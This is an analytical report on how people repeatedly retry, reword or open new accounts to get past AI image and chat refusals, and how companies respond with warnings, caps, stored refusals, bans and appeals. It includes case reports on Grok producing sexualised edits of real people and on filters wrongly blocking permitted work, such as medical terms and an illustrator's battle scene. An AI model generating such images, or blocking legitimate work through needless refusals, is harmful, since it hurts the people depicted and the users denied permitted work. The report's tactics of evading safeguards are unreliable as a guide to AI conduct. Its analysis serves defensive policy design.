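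The simplest protection is to delete histories sooner, but this also helps anyone who probes slowly. A company could keep the text of refused requests for a short time, then keep only a count of refusals by subject. The count would still give some evidence of persistence and expose much less about the person, but a reviewer could no longer check whether the old refusals were right.

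## How people respond to refusals and warnings: user studies

Someone whose request is refused can drop it, reword it, send it again or take it to another product. The company chooses the wording of the refusal, so it matters whether that wording changes what people do next. Studies of chatbots mostly measure how people feel about a refusal. The best evidence on what people do comes from websites that warn visitors who look for illegal sexual material.

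### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how users respond to refusals from 15 models in the LMSYS and WildChat chat logs. Because models sample their refusals, two people can send nearly the same request and only one of them gets a refusal. Comparing what the two do next separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the subject. For about half of the models that allowed a precise estimate, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect, though the estimate for one pointed towards more engagement, which Kireyev traced to users who retried the refused request.

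A company that judges its refusal messages by engagement alone could therefore mistake probing for satisfaction. A drop in engagement is also ambiguous, because a user who leaves may go elsewhere. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews on mental health support in which one person turned to Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT, while others later came to accept the refusal. The method costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations, so a company could use it to compare how often users retry after different kinds of message.

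### How the style of a refusal affects users

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested refusal styles on 480 Americans, who each rated eight replies from four mock chatbots. Each chatbot covered a different sensitive area, such as privacy or false information. Participants asked each chatbot two harmless-sounding questions, one in a benign role and one in a malicious role. For example, a question about how vaccines work might come from a medical student or from someone writing a speech against vaccination. For one group, the chatbots answered fully when the role was benign and withheld a full answer when it was malicious. For the other group, they did the reverse.

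The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the published regression results.

| Reply | Helpful | Transparent | Frustrating | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.4 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial help | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of something safer | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Bare refusal | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

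Giving a reason made a refusal seem much more transparent but only about half a point less frustrating. Partial help, which gave general information on the subject without usable details, did far better. It cut the loss in every positive rating by more than half compared with a bare refusal.

The partial answers never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants still rated them slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, so many probably didn't notice. In a real product, a user who doesn't know that a rule limited the answer may think it is just poor and ask again, which would leave near-duplicate requests in the log.

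Zheng and colleagues report that people in malicious roles reacted more negatively to refusals than people in benign ones, but their published figures don't support this. The design ties together the role, the reply and whether the reply suited the role, so the three effects have to be added up. After a bare refusal, average frustration comes to about 5.4 for people in benign roles and 4.9 for people in malicious roles. The averages are 4.8 and 4.4 when the refusal includes a reason, and 3.4 for both groups when the reply gives partial help. An angry reply to a refusal is therefore poor evidence of probing, since innocent users may be angrier.

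All of these findings come from role-play with prepared replies, in which participants didn't need the answer and couldn't try again. A refusal to explain how vaccines work also looks absurd, so the ratings probably overstate how much refusing a plainly prohibited request would annoy people.

Models rarely refuse in the style these participants preferred. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 responses. The models declined in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% claimed to be unable to help. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its own. About 55% of refusals offered help with something else and 39% provided it. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals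 by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in at most 4% of those by models from early 2026.

Refusing a request for an ethical reason places the fault with the user, which is harsh if the model has misunderstood them. Li and colleagues suggest that giving such a reason could shame people or provoke them to contest the refusal. But they studied only the models' outputs, and they list users' attempts to negotiate the boundary among the effects that still need testing.

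### Partial help and safe completions

OpenAI has trained models to give partial help. The method in its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) bases training on the safety of the model's output, whereas conventional refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply or refuse. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity and gains reward for helping, either directly or indirectly. For example, someone who asks how burglars defeat a certain lock might get advice on choosing a better one.

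OpenAI tested the method in controlled experiments and by comparing GPT-5, which uses it, with the earlier model o3. OpenAI reports that responses using the method were safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, that the remaining failures were less severe, and that the answers were much more helpful. The GPT-5 comparison alone can't isolate the method's effect, because the two models differ in other ways. The main results don't measure repeated attempts, so they don't show whether people try again less often.

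An honest user who gets most of what they need from a partial answer should have less reason to retry, and a prober who eventually succeeds may get something less harmful. But partial answers also make probing harder to detect. A detector that looks for repeated refusals will miss a person who receives 20 evasive answers, unless the company also records each time the model withheld something.

Keeping the refusal explicit would avoid that problem. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and safer alternatives. The user then knows that a limit applies, and the company can count the refusal. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that users may like this approach less, because their participants much preferred partial help to open refusals with an alternative.

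### Specific and vague explanations

The main argument for specific refusal messages is that they help users who were refused by mistake. Suppose an honest user succeeds on 40% of retries after a vague message and on 80% after a specific one. The user would then meet an average of 1.5 further refusals before succeeding with vague messages, and 0.25 with specific ones. This would save the user time and leave fewer innocent runs of refusals in the data that a detector has to sort.

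The argument for a vague refusal message is that a detailed one could help a prober. If a detailed reason helped a prober raise the per-attempt probability of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, the chance of success within 100 attempts would rise from 9.5% to 26%. These figures are illustrative, and none of the studies in this section measured either increase. Zheng and colleagues come closest, but they compared bare and explained refusals only by ratings.

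"Specific" can mean several things, however, and they don't help both kinds of user equally:

- The rule that applies, such as a ban on sexual images of real people, is usually public already. Naming it helps an honest user and tells a prober little.
- The part of the request that caused the problem helps an honest user most, but it also shows a prober what to change.
- The check that stopped the request, and how close the request came to passing, is of little use to most people and of great use to a prober.
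- The consequences of continuing, such as a strike on the account, may discourage a prober without teaching them anything about the checks.

A reasonable default would be for the message to name the rule and any consequence, but leave out scores and the names of checks. Whether it also identifies the part of the request that triggered the refusal should depend on the harm. A precise hint is justified for a false alarm over a cartoon character, but not for a request that appears to seek sexual images of a child. An honest user refused for the second reason needs a way to appeal.

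### Trials of warning messages

Randomised trials have tested messages about consequences on people who were looking for sexual material. For *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues built a real bodybuilding website with fake advertisements for "barely legal" pornography, a legal stand-in for child sexual abuse material. Visitors did not know they were in a study. Those who clicked an advertisement went either straight to the site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first, and the researchers counted how many then tried to enter.

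Two later trials used the same approach. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, advertised free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*, compared warnings about the law with therapeutic messages.

| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter, no warning | Tried to enter, after a warning |
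|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" pornography | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62% |
| 2022, sharing sexual images | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| 2024, "barely legal" pornography | 474 | about 75% | 35% to 47% |

The trials randomly assigned who saw a warning, so the differences are good evidence that the messages caused people to turn back. In the 2021 trial, the most effective messages were about illegality and about police tracing internet addresses. The odds of turning back were 2.99 and 2.64 times those of the group without a warning, respectively. Messages about harm to viewers or to the people pictured had less effect. In the 2024 trial, adding an image did not help, but all the messages worked, including the therapeutic ones, so the threat of punishment may not be essential.

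The trials did not measure whether people kept trying after a warning. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department programme that reviews crime prevention research, rates these warnings "effective" but reports that the researchers deleted repeat internet addresses in the first two trials. Anyone who passed the entrance page found only a maintenance notice, so they had nothing to gain by continuing. The researchers also could not tell whether those who turned back looked elsewhere.

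Warnings may matter less to people who are already committed. In interviews for *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most people who had viewed indecent images of children had never seen a warning online, and the few who had seen one continued. These interviews can't show how often warnings work, because people whom a warning stopped early would probably not be in the sample.

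### A warning and chatbot on Pornhub

The largest field evidence comes from the pornography site Pornhub. In February 2021 it began showing a warning to people in the UK who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material, and in March 2022 it added a chatbot that pointed users to a confidential helpline. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *rethink chatbot evaluation* page, the list of banned terms has more than 28,000 entries. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) assessed the results for the foundation, a child protection organisation that ran the project with Pornhub's owner, Aylo, and the charity behind the helpline.

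The evaluation had no control group, and its data begin in July 2021, five months after the warning appeared, so it can't show how many people searched for such material before the warning. It compares the share of searches that triggered a warning in three Julys. The share was 0.101% in 2021, with the warning alone, 0.080% in 2022, with the chatbot as well, and 0.088% in 2023, when the chatbot was switched off for most of the month. These figures are consistent with the chatbot having a modest effect. But Pornhub had also changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before July 2023, and other things may have changed over the two years.

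Scanlan and colleagues found that almost 82% of the sessions with a warning had only one, and they interpret this as a sign that people stopped. This is weak evidence because sessions with one warning contained about 25 searches on average and some of the listed terms are ambiguous, so many of these people may never have meant to search for such material again. Others may have moved to another site, as the evaluation acknowledges.

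The counts are more informative about people who continue. The next table is calculated from the number of sessions with each total of warnings.

| Warnings so far | Sessions that reached this number | Share that triggered another |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,178,513 | 18% |
| 2 | 394,420 | 29% |
| 3 | 115,014 | 40% |
| 4 | 46,379 | 43% |
| 5 | 20,132 | 52% |
| 6 | 10,407 | 54% |
| 7 | 5,626 | 61% |

Each further warning reached a more persistent group, just as the requests left after many attempts in the Beta mixture are the harder ones. Part of the rise comes from session length. A session here means activity linked to one browser cookie, which can last for weeks, and longer sessions leave more time for another warning. Some people also account for several sessions.

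Few people accepted help. Across roughly 2.8 million displays of the chatbot, the evaluation counted 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the helpline's website and at least 68 calls or chats by 46 people. The number of displays is uncertain because the partners' records conflict. Interest in the chatbot fell over time, and Scanlan and colleagues suspect that people got used to the message.

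The warning also had drawbacks. Some callers panicked and thought the police would come for them, and others only wanted the helpline to remove the warning. About a fifth of chatbot users typed messages instead of pressing its buttons, and the chatbot handled about half of the sampled typed conversations badly. One user wrote that they had searched for the word by accident and asked how to get rid of the message.

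### How far this carries over to AI generators

These results apply only partly to generators. Repeating a banned search on Pornhub is pointless because the term triggers the warning every time, but a generator that refuses may comply on the next attempt, which takes a click and a few seconds. Generator users have also already described what they want, whereas many visitors in the trials had only clicked an advertisement. Both differences suggest that a warning would stop fewer people in a generator.

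The strongest messages in the 2021 trial also concerned the law. A company can truthfully show them to users who request sexual images of children, but much of what companies prohibit is legal, and a threat of arrest would then be false. A company whose users have accounts can instead warn of a penalty it controls, such as suspension, but the trials didn't test that kind of warning.

The most important unanswered question is whether a warning works more than once. In the 2021 trial, the best message cut attempts to enter by about a third. Without warnings, a prober who makes 100 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If a warning after the first refusal made a third of such probers quit and later warnings had no effect, the average chance would fall to about 6.4%. If every warning made a third of the remaining probers quit, it would fall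 to about 0.3%.

The Pornhub counts suggest the first case, since the people who remain after several warnings seem the least likely to stop, but the counts can't settle the question without a control group. A company could test this by randomly varying the message after the first, third and tenth refusal and counting how many near-duplicate requests follow. Until someone does this, it would be unwise to rely on a fifth warning where a limit on attempts would work.

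## Company documents: limits, persistent refusals, suspensions and appeals

AI companies publish rules, mostly in general terms, on what they will do, or reserve the right to do, about repeated violations. There is less evidence of what they actually do, and it comes from a few published counts, press reports and users' complaints.

### What the companies say

OpenAI's rules are the most detailed. A help page updated in November 2026 lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the reasons for a warning, and says that OpenAI may permanently close an account if violations continue after a warning. OpenAI's undated page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a milder response to most violations, typically a warning or a blocked response, and says that OpenAI bans accounts for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances". Under these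 rules, a single blocked image usually has no further consequences for the user.

OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and sends warnings. OpenAI may then disable one service or the whole account. According to the report, human reviewers typically decide on the individual violations that can lead to termination. *Our commitment to community safety*, an OpenAI post from April 2026, also describes trained staff who assess a flagged conversation alongside the user's behaviour over time.

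Anthropic describes a similar approach. On a help page, as of the end of October 2026, it says that it warns users whose prompts seem to violate its policy and may ban accounts for repeated violations. For companies that build products on its models through its programming interface (API), warnings depend on thresholds for the whole account, so a company with thousands of users could get a warning because of a few of them.

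Under its *Community Guidelines*, Midjourney blocks some inputs automatically, and moderators may warn users, give them a time-out or block them from the service (archived on 11 September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies; ConductAtlas, 2026). Failed attempts to break the rules also count as violations, and an input may be prohibited even if the automatic check lets it through. Midjourney promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people with its editing tool, and suspension or a ban without refund for any attempt to break the rules with that tool.

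Google's rule is the vaguest. ConductAtlas quotes undated wording under which Google may suspend or terminate access to its generative AI services for policy violations. The wording also mentions severe or repeated violations.

None of these documents gives the number of violations that leads to a suspension. Secrecy makes the limit harder to exploit, since a prober who knew that the fifth violation closed the account could safely commit four. But honest users can't tell how close they are to losing an account, and outsiders can't check whether the company applies the same limit to everyone.

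### Measures that lower the chance of success

The most basic measure is to run the output filter on every regeneration, including each picture in a set and each round of an edit. OpenAI says it checks prompts, outputs and uploads in ChatGPT and its image generator. Filtering lowers the chance that a prohibited picture gets through on any one attempt, but a user who finds a kind of picture the filter can't recognise may succeed nearly every time.

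The filter burdens people whose permitted work is close to what the rules forbid. If it wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures, it will block at least one picture in about 4% of four-picture sets. Fixed word lists do worse. MIT Technology Review (2023) found that Midjourney blocked words such as "placenta" and "cervix" while allowing "liver" and "kidney", and that it sometimes locked out users who had tried a banned word. A midwife who needed one of those words to make a teaching poster would have been blocked every time she tried. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the list a stopgap while the company improved its AI.

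A persistent refusal is a stored block that the product returns when a prober repeats a request or submits a near-duplicate, so retrying no longer generates a new response. DeVilling observed similar behavior within a ChatGPT conversation, but the OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney documents cited here don't describe this kind of stored refusal.

However, storing refusals also preserves mistaken ones. In OpenAI's 2025 test, the fullest set of safeguards refused about 14% of permitted requests. If those refusals were random, one retry would cut the share to about 2%, while persistent refusals would keep it at 14%. The real gain from a retry is smaller because some permitted requests are refused nearly every time, and the users making those requests also need a way past the block.

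A narrow definition of a near-duplicate lets a prober get past a stored refusal by slightly changing the request, while a broad one extends a mistaken refusal to similar requests that the filter would have allowed. A company could limit the harm from mistaken refusals by storing refusals only for serious categories, applying each one only to the account that triggered it, and deleting it when a reviewer finds a mistake.

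A company can also give a weaker answer without telling the user. ConductAtlas quotes a clause of Anthropic's policy, from a version dated April 2026, that lets the company "block or modify model outputs when inputs violate our Usage Policy". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, after a backlash in June, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. A silent downgrade gives a prober less to learn from but, like an unannounced partial answer, may lead an honest user to ask again.

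### Measures that limit the number of attempts

A product could remove the retry or variation button after a block, so that the user has to type a new request. This would stop reflexive clicking and slow each attempt. It would also take away an easy fix from users whose picture failed by chance, and it wouldn't affect software that sends requests through an API.

Removing the regenerate button may backfire, because a user who can't resend a request will probably reword it. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, a well-chosen rewording worked much better than repetition. The effect would be smaller for ordinary users, who can't test rewordings in advance. Still, a company that removes the button should also limit reworded versions of the blocked request.

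A general cap limits everyone's attempts, whatever they ask for. It works without a detector and without accusing anyone, but it restricts the heaviest users most. A cap of 20 attempts a day would have interrupted many of the long sessions in the 2022 logs of Stable Diffusion prompts.

A limit on speed is much weaker than a cap on the total. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, limits one of its image models to five requests a second, according to its undated developer page *grok-imagine-image-quality*. At that speed, 1,000 attempts take less than four minutes. The price is a stronger restraint. At $0.05 for a standard image, 1,000 attempts cost $50, which would deter a bored teenager but probably not someone with a commercial motive.

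According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an undated guide for API customers, the company may hold back its reply to a user who seems to be violating policy while it runs further checks. OpenAI calls this an initial, lower-consequence intervention. If the reply fails the checks, the user sees none of it, so the measure makes repeated attempts slower and less likely to succeed. A 30-second delay on each reply would add more than eight hours to a run of 1,000 attempts, but only seven minutes a week for someone who regenerates twice a day.

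OpenAI extended such checks to some biology and cybersecurity requests in ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* told users that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule. It also advised people whose request is allowed to try again with a narrower version. An honest user who follows this advice produces the same pattern used to detect probing, a refusal followed by a near-duplicate request. A company that gives this advice shouldn't count the retry as a strike.

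### Penalties on accounts

Warnings and suspensions work by making people less willing or able to keep trying. They don't change the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so, as the strike calculation showed, they work best when that chance is already low.

According to OpenAI's guide for API customers, classifiers sort requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a customer organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The guide says OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to risky or suspicious biological and chemical activity, so the procedure doesn't show how the company treats other requests, such as those for sexual images.

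The seven days give an honest company time to find the user responsible. OpenAI encourages customers to attach a stable code, called a safety identifier, to each end user's requests, so that it can block one person after a high-confidence violation without affecting the others. The identifiers are optional, but without them everyone at the organisation could lose access because of one user's behaviour.

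OpenAI acknowledges that it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, which is a serious flaw because a mistaken block can't be reversed. The developer could give the user a new identifier, but this would also let a blocked prober back in. OpenAI asks developers to make sure that blocked users can't simply open a new account.

Free accounts can undo a strike rule almost completely. In the earlier strike example, a prober facing suspension at the first strike had about a 2% chance of success per account. With 35 accounts, the chance rises to 50%. That takes roughly 690 attempts, the same number that would give a 50% chance without strikes, so the rule adds only the time needed to register the accounts.

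Companies respond by trying to link accounts. OpenAI says in its April post that it may ban a user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones, and Midjourney allows one account per person. Neither company publishes how often this works. Charging for access makes each new account more expensive, but determined people may already be paying. When X limited Grok's image generation to paying users in January 2026, Ashley St Clair, a target of fake images, told Fortune (2026) that many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

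Identity checks make a ban harder to escape, but they also exclude people without suitable documents and attach a legal name to private conversations. OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age, and a help page from June 2026 lists failure to do so as a reason for deactivation. Customers in Italy have 60 days to complete the age check.

### Verified access for professionals

Some people have good reasons to ask for things a company won't provide to the public. A security researcher, for example, may need to reproduce an attack to fix the weakness behind it. A company can check who these users are and then allow requests it would otherwise refuse.

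OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers as it stood in late November 2026, describes a reviewed programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Its two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, require separate approval. Each approval covers a particular person or service for a particular model and product, and doesn't extend to the rest of the customer's company. OpenAI also runs a special access programme for life science research.

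Verified access makes a professional's permitted request more likely to succeed. It fails if an approved person misuses it or someone else gets into their account, which is a reason to keep each approval narrow. Freelancers, students and small organisations may find it harder to prove what they do. These two programmes also do not help crime writers or medical illustrators, whose trades have no comparable proof of good faith.

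People outside the programme remain subject to the ordinary thresholds. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research because it is still calibrating them. If a customer's traffic exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access for seven days, though the customer can ask support to restore it sooner. For organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, since it has less history to rely on, so these customers may face more interruptions.

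### An illustrator and a persistent prober

The effect of a limit depends heavily on what triggers it. Suppose an illustrator is drawing a medieval battle for a school history book with a product that allows battle scenes without gore. She needs 30 attempts in one afternoon to get the horses and the light right, and the output filter wrongly blocks two of them. Another user keeps asking the same product for a nude picture of a colleague. Each of his attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the product blocks those that fail.

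The company is considering two designs. One is a general cap of 20 attempts a day. The other stops work on a particular picture once the filter has blocked three of the last five attempts at it. The user can still make anything else, and the stop stays in place until a person reviews it. The figures are illustrative.

| | General cap | Limit triggered by blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| What the illustrator sees | Two blocks, then a notice after the 20th attempt that she must wait until tomorrow | Two blocks that name the rule on gore, and no limit |
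| What the prober sees | Up to 20 blocks, then the same notice | Three blocks, then a notice that the product won't draw this picture, with a link to request a review |
| Prober's chance of success on the first day | 18% | 3% |
| Prober's chance of success after a week | 75% | 3% |

The general cap fails both tests. It stops the illustrator ten attempts short of a picture that breaks no rule, and it resets daily, so the prober can keep trying. The limit on blocked requests would lose much of its advantage if it also reset daily, since the prober's chance of success over a week would rise to about 19%.

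How the limit is triggered matters to the illustrator too. If the filter wrongly blocks one in 15 of her attempts, a rule that cuts users off at their third block would affect about a third of illustrators like her within 30 attempts. Requiring three blocks in the last five attempts would reduce that to about 4%. An illustrator whose scene is closer to the line, with three in ten attempts blocked, would probably still reach the limit that afternoon. She needs a review quick enough to be useful, and the product should save the result so that the filter's next mistake about the same scene doesn't count against her.

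The prober's side of the table also assumes that every failed attempt ends in a block, which favours the limit. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5, most prompts for sexual content did end in a block, so the limit should work well there. Most prompts for political content produced a safe image instead, which doesn't count as a block, so the limit would rarely take effect.

Whether the illustrator is an innocent user depends on the product's rules. Midjourney's definition of gore includes blood and violence, such as shooting or bombing someone. Her blocks there might be correct, and a clear message about the rule would help her more than a right to appeal.

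### What enforcement figures reveal

Anthropic publishes the most useful figures on bans. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026, updated in July), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The page doesn't explain the rise. The total can't be read as a count of probers because it covers breaches of the terms of service and accounts from unsupported countries as well as prohibited content.

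In the same half-year, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. For the second half of 2024, Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans, 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. Users appealed between 3% and 4% of bans in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% to nearly 11%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously.

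These numbers give only a wide range for wrongful bans. The 42,000 reversals, 0.4% of all bans in the first half of 2026, are close to a minimum because some wrongly banned people never appeal. If the bans that nobody appealed were mistaken as often as the others, about 1.2 million would have been wrong. The actual number is probably well below that, since someone who opened hundreds of accounts to send spam has little reason to appeal. Calculating the false positive rate would also require knowing how many legitimate users Anthropic has.

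OpenAI publishes less on this question. In November 2026, its *Trust & transparency* page showed government data requests and child safety reports for the first half of the year, but no worldwide count of bans or appeals. Its EU report for 2024 discusses accuracy and possible errors but gives no error rate for account terminations. The only figure in that discussion is a 42% improvement in a moderation model on an internal test.

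OpenAI does report data on EU complaints, in separate data files. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that warnings to users are counted as suspensions and that a single piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so the number of suspensions will overstate how many people lost access. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) describes ChatGPT's designation in August as a very large service under EU rules. Stricter rules will therefore apply to ChatGPT by January 2027, which could lead to fuller reporting.

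Midjourney's guidelines contain no enforcement figures or appeal procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic let banned users request a review. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) says that the company will reverse an action after a successful appeal, but may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

Complaints suggest that the process doesn't always work as described. *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that the suspension email mentioned an earlier warning the user could not find. *Open AI account blocked without clear reason* complains of a notice that didn't name the rule and appeals that got no reply. Nobody has verified either complaint, and people whom OpenAI banned correctly may also claim innocence. An outside auditor could still check some of these points, such as whether every banned user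 received the warning that the record shows.

### Automated bans on social platforms

The better-documented cases of wrongful bans come from social platforms. Their error rates don't apply to AI generators, where moderation covers private requests rather than posts, but a mistaken ban does similar harm.

In March 2026, Meta said it would give AI more power to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases that the New York Times reported. Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged the accounts for fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review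 appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that the five bans the newspaper asked about were made by its older tools. The 13% figure means little without the underlying error rate. If automation also led Meta to make 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would be about the same.

Penalties based on an account's history can punish the owner for someone else's actions. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. An AI company that suspends an account for a run of prohibited requests could make the same mistake. OpenAI has a separate procedure for accounts that someone else may have accessed, and it asks people who appeal to give the dates of any suspected intrusion.

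Pinterest users who win an appeal can face the same moderation error again on their next image. In early 2026, 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* described how Pinterest kept removing artist Tiana Oreglia's reference images of women, even when the women were fully clothed. She won most of her appeals but had to keep filing new ones. Another user said that Pinterest wrongly labelled hand-drawn work as modified by AI, removed the label after an appeal and then labelled the next drawing. Each round took 24 to 48 hours. Pinterest says that a person reviews appeals, which may well be true, but the corrections evidently didn't reach the software that made the mistakes.

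Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that hears disputes from users across the EU, overturned the platforms' decisions in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so rulings, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reported that the centre received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, and that account suspensions were among the most common subjects. People who take a dispute that far probably have the strongest cases, so the share overturned is a poor measure of the platforms' decisions in general.

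The centre's rulings have no legal force. By August 2025, Meta had carried out about 100 of the reversals, according to Courthouse News. At the time of its first report, the centre covered Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest but no AI generators, so someone who lost a ChatGPT or Midjourney account could not take the dispute there.

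## Two case reports: Grok's image tool and the New York Times suit against OpenAI

Companies keep most of what they know about repeated attempts private, but two disputes have made some of it public. One concerns sexualised pictures that people made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In the other, the New York Times is suing OpenAI over articles that ChatGPT reproduced, and the two sides disagree about how many attempts that took.

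### How Grok's limits changed during 2026

In December 2025, X, the social network that hosts Grok, added an image-editing feature. Users could publicly ask Grok to alter a photo someone else had posted, and Grok posted the result as a reply. By early January, many people were asking it to undress women, and some of the pictures showed children.

X first responded by threatening users and did not change the tool. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), X's safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

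On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request pictures from Grok's public account. Payment does help investigators trace a request, but X announced no limit on how often a subscriber could try and no change to what Grok would draw. Journalists soon pointed out that free users could still make such pictures in Grok's separate app and on its website.

On 14 January, X first restricted what Grok would draw. It said Grok's public account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying users. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. A regional block like this leaves the same request open to people elsewhere.

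Nine Reuters reporters then gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and colleagues, fully clothed, and asked for sexualised versions. It complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% may be due to chance, which would produce a gap that size about one time in ten in samples this small. Grok's public account had stopped producing such pictures in large numbers, but the private chatbot had not.

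At a success rate of 67%, a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 89% if the attempts were independent. Repeated attempts were hardly necessary, so capping them would have achieved little.

By April, users were complaining that Grok refused harmless edits. The complaints suggest that the filter had become stricter, but without a count of refused edits they can't show how many ordinary users it affected.

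In June, Wired still found prohibited images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes this as a hosting problem. Failing to remove an image is a different failure from generating a new one, and a hosted image doesn't show how many attempts it took to make.

### Estimates of the number of pictures

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised pictures on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures Grok posted in that period. Software sorted the sample, and people checked the pictures that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and about 100 pictures appeared to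 show a child in a sexualised way. The group scaled these shares to the full 4.6 million.

The sample is large enough to make the 3 million figure precise to within about 1%. The figure for children rests on only about 100 pictures, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That claim is too strong, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the group's category may be broader than the legal one.

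The larger figure depends more on the definition of "sexualised". The group included people in underwear or swimwear, and it did not establish whether they had consented. The New York Times made its own, more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women among 4.4 million posted over nine days, or about 41%. Both estimates are far too high for the problem to have been a rare failure, but neither is a count of prohibited pictures.

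The campaign group's sample also ended the day before X limited the tool to subscribers, so it can't show whether any of the later changes worked.

No public data show how many attempts each Grok user made, so the effect of repetition is unknown. Three million pictures could come from 3 million people who asked once, or from 100,000 people who asked 30 times each. A cap of ten pictures per person would have prevented none of them in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second. The samples also contain only pictures that Grok posted and leave out refused requests, so the 65% is a share of outputs and doesn't show how often requests succeeded.

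The closest thing to a per-user figure comes from India. After a government warning, X said it had blocked more than 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts there (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). That is about six pieces per account, but the deleted accounts may not have made all the blocked content, and each piece could have taken any number of attempts.

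### What regulators and courts have done

Jahangir found that by late January, authorities in at least eight countries had confirmed action against X and xAI. Malaysia blocked Grok and restored access after X added safety measures. A few days later, two-thirds of the requests in the second Reuters test still worked. Indonesia made access conditional on stricter moderation, and Canada's privacy commissioner widened an existing investigation.

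The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The investigation was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A proper assessment could have recorded how often Grok refused requests and how often users tried again.

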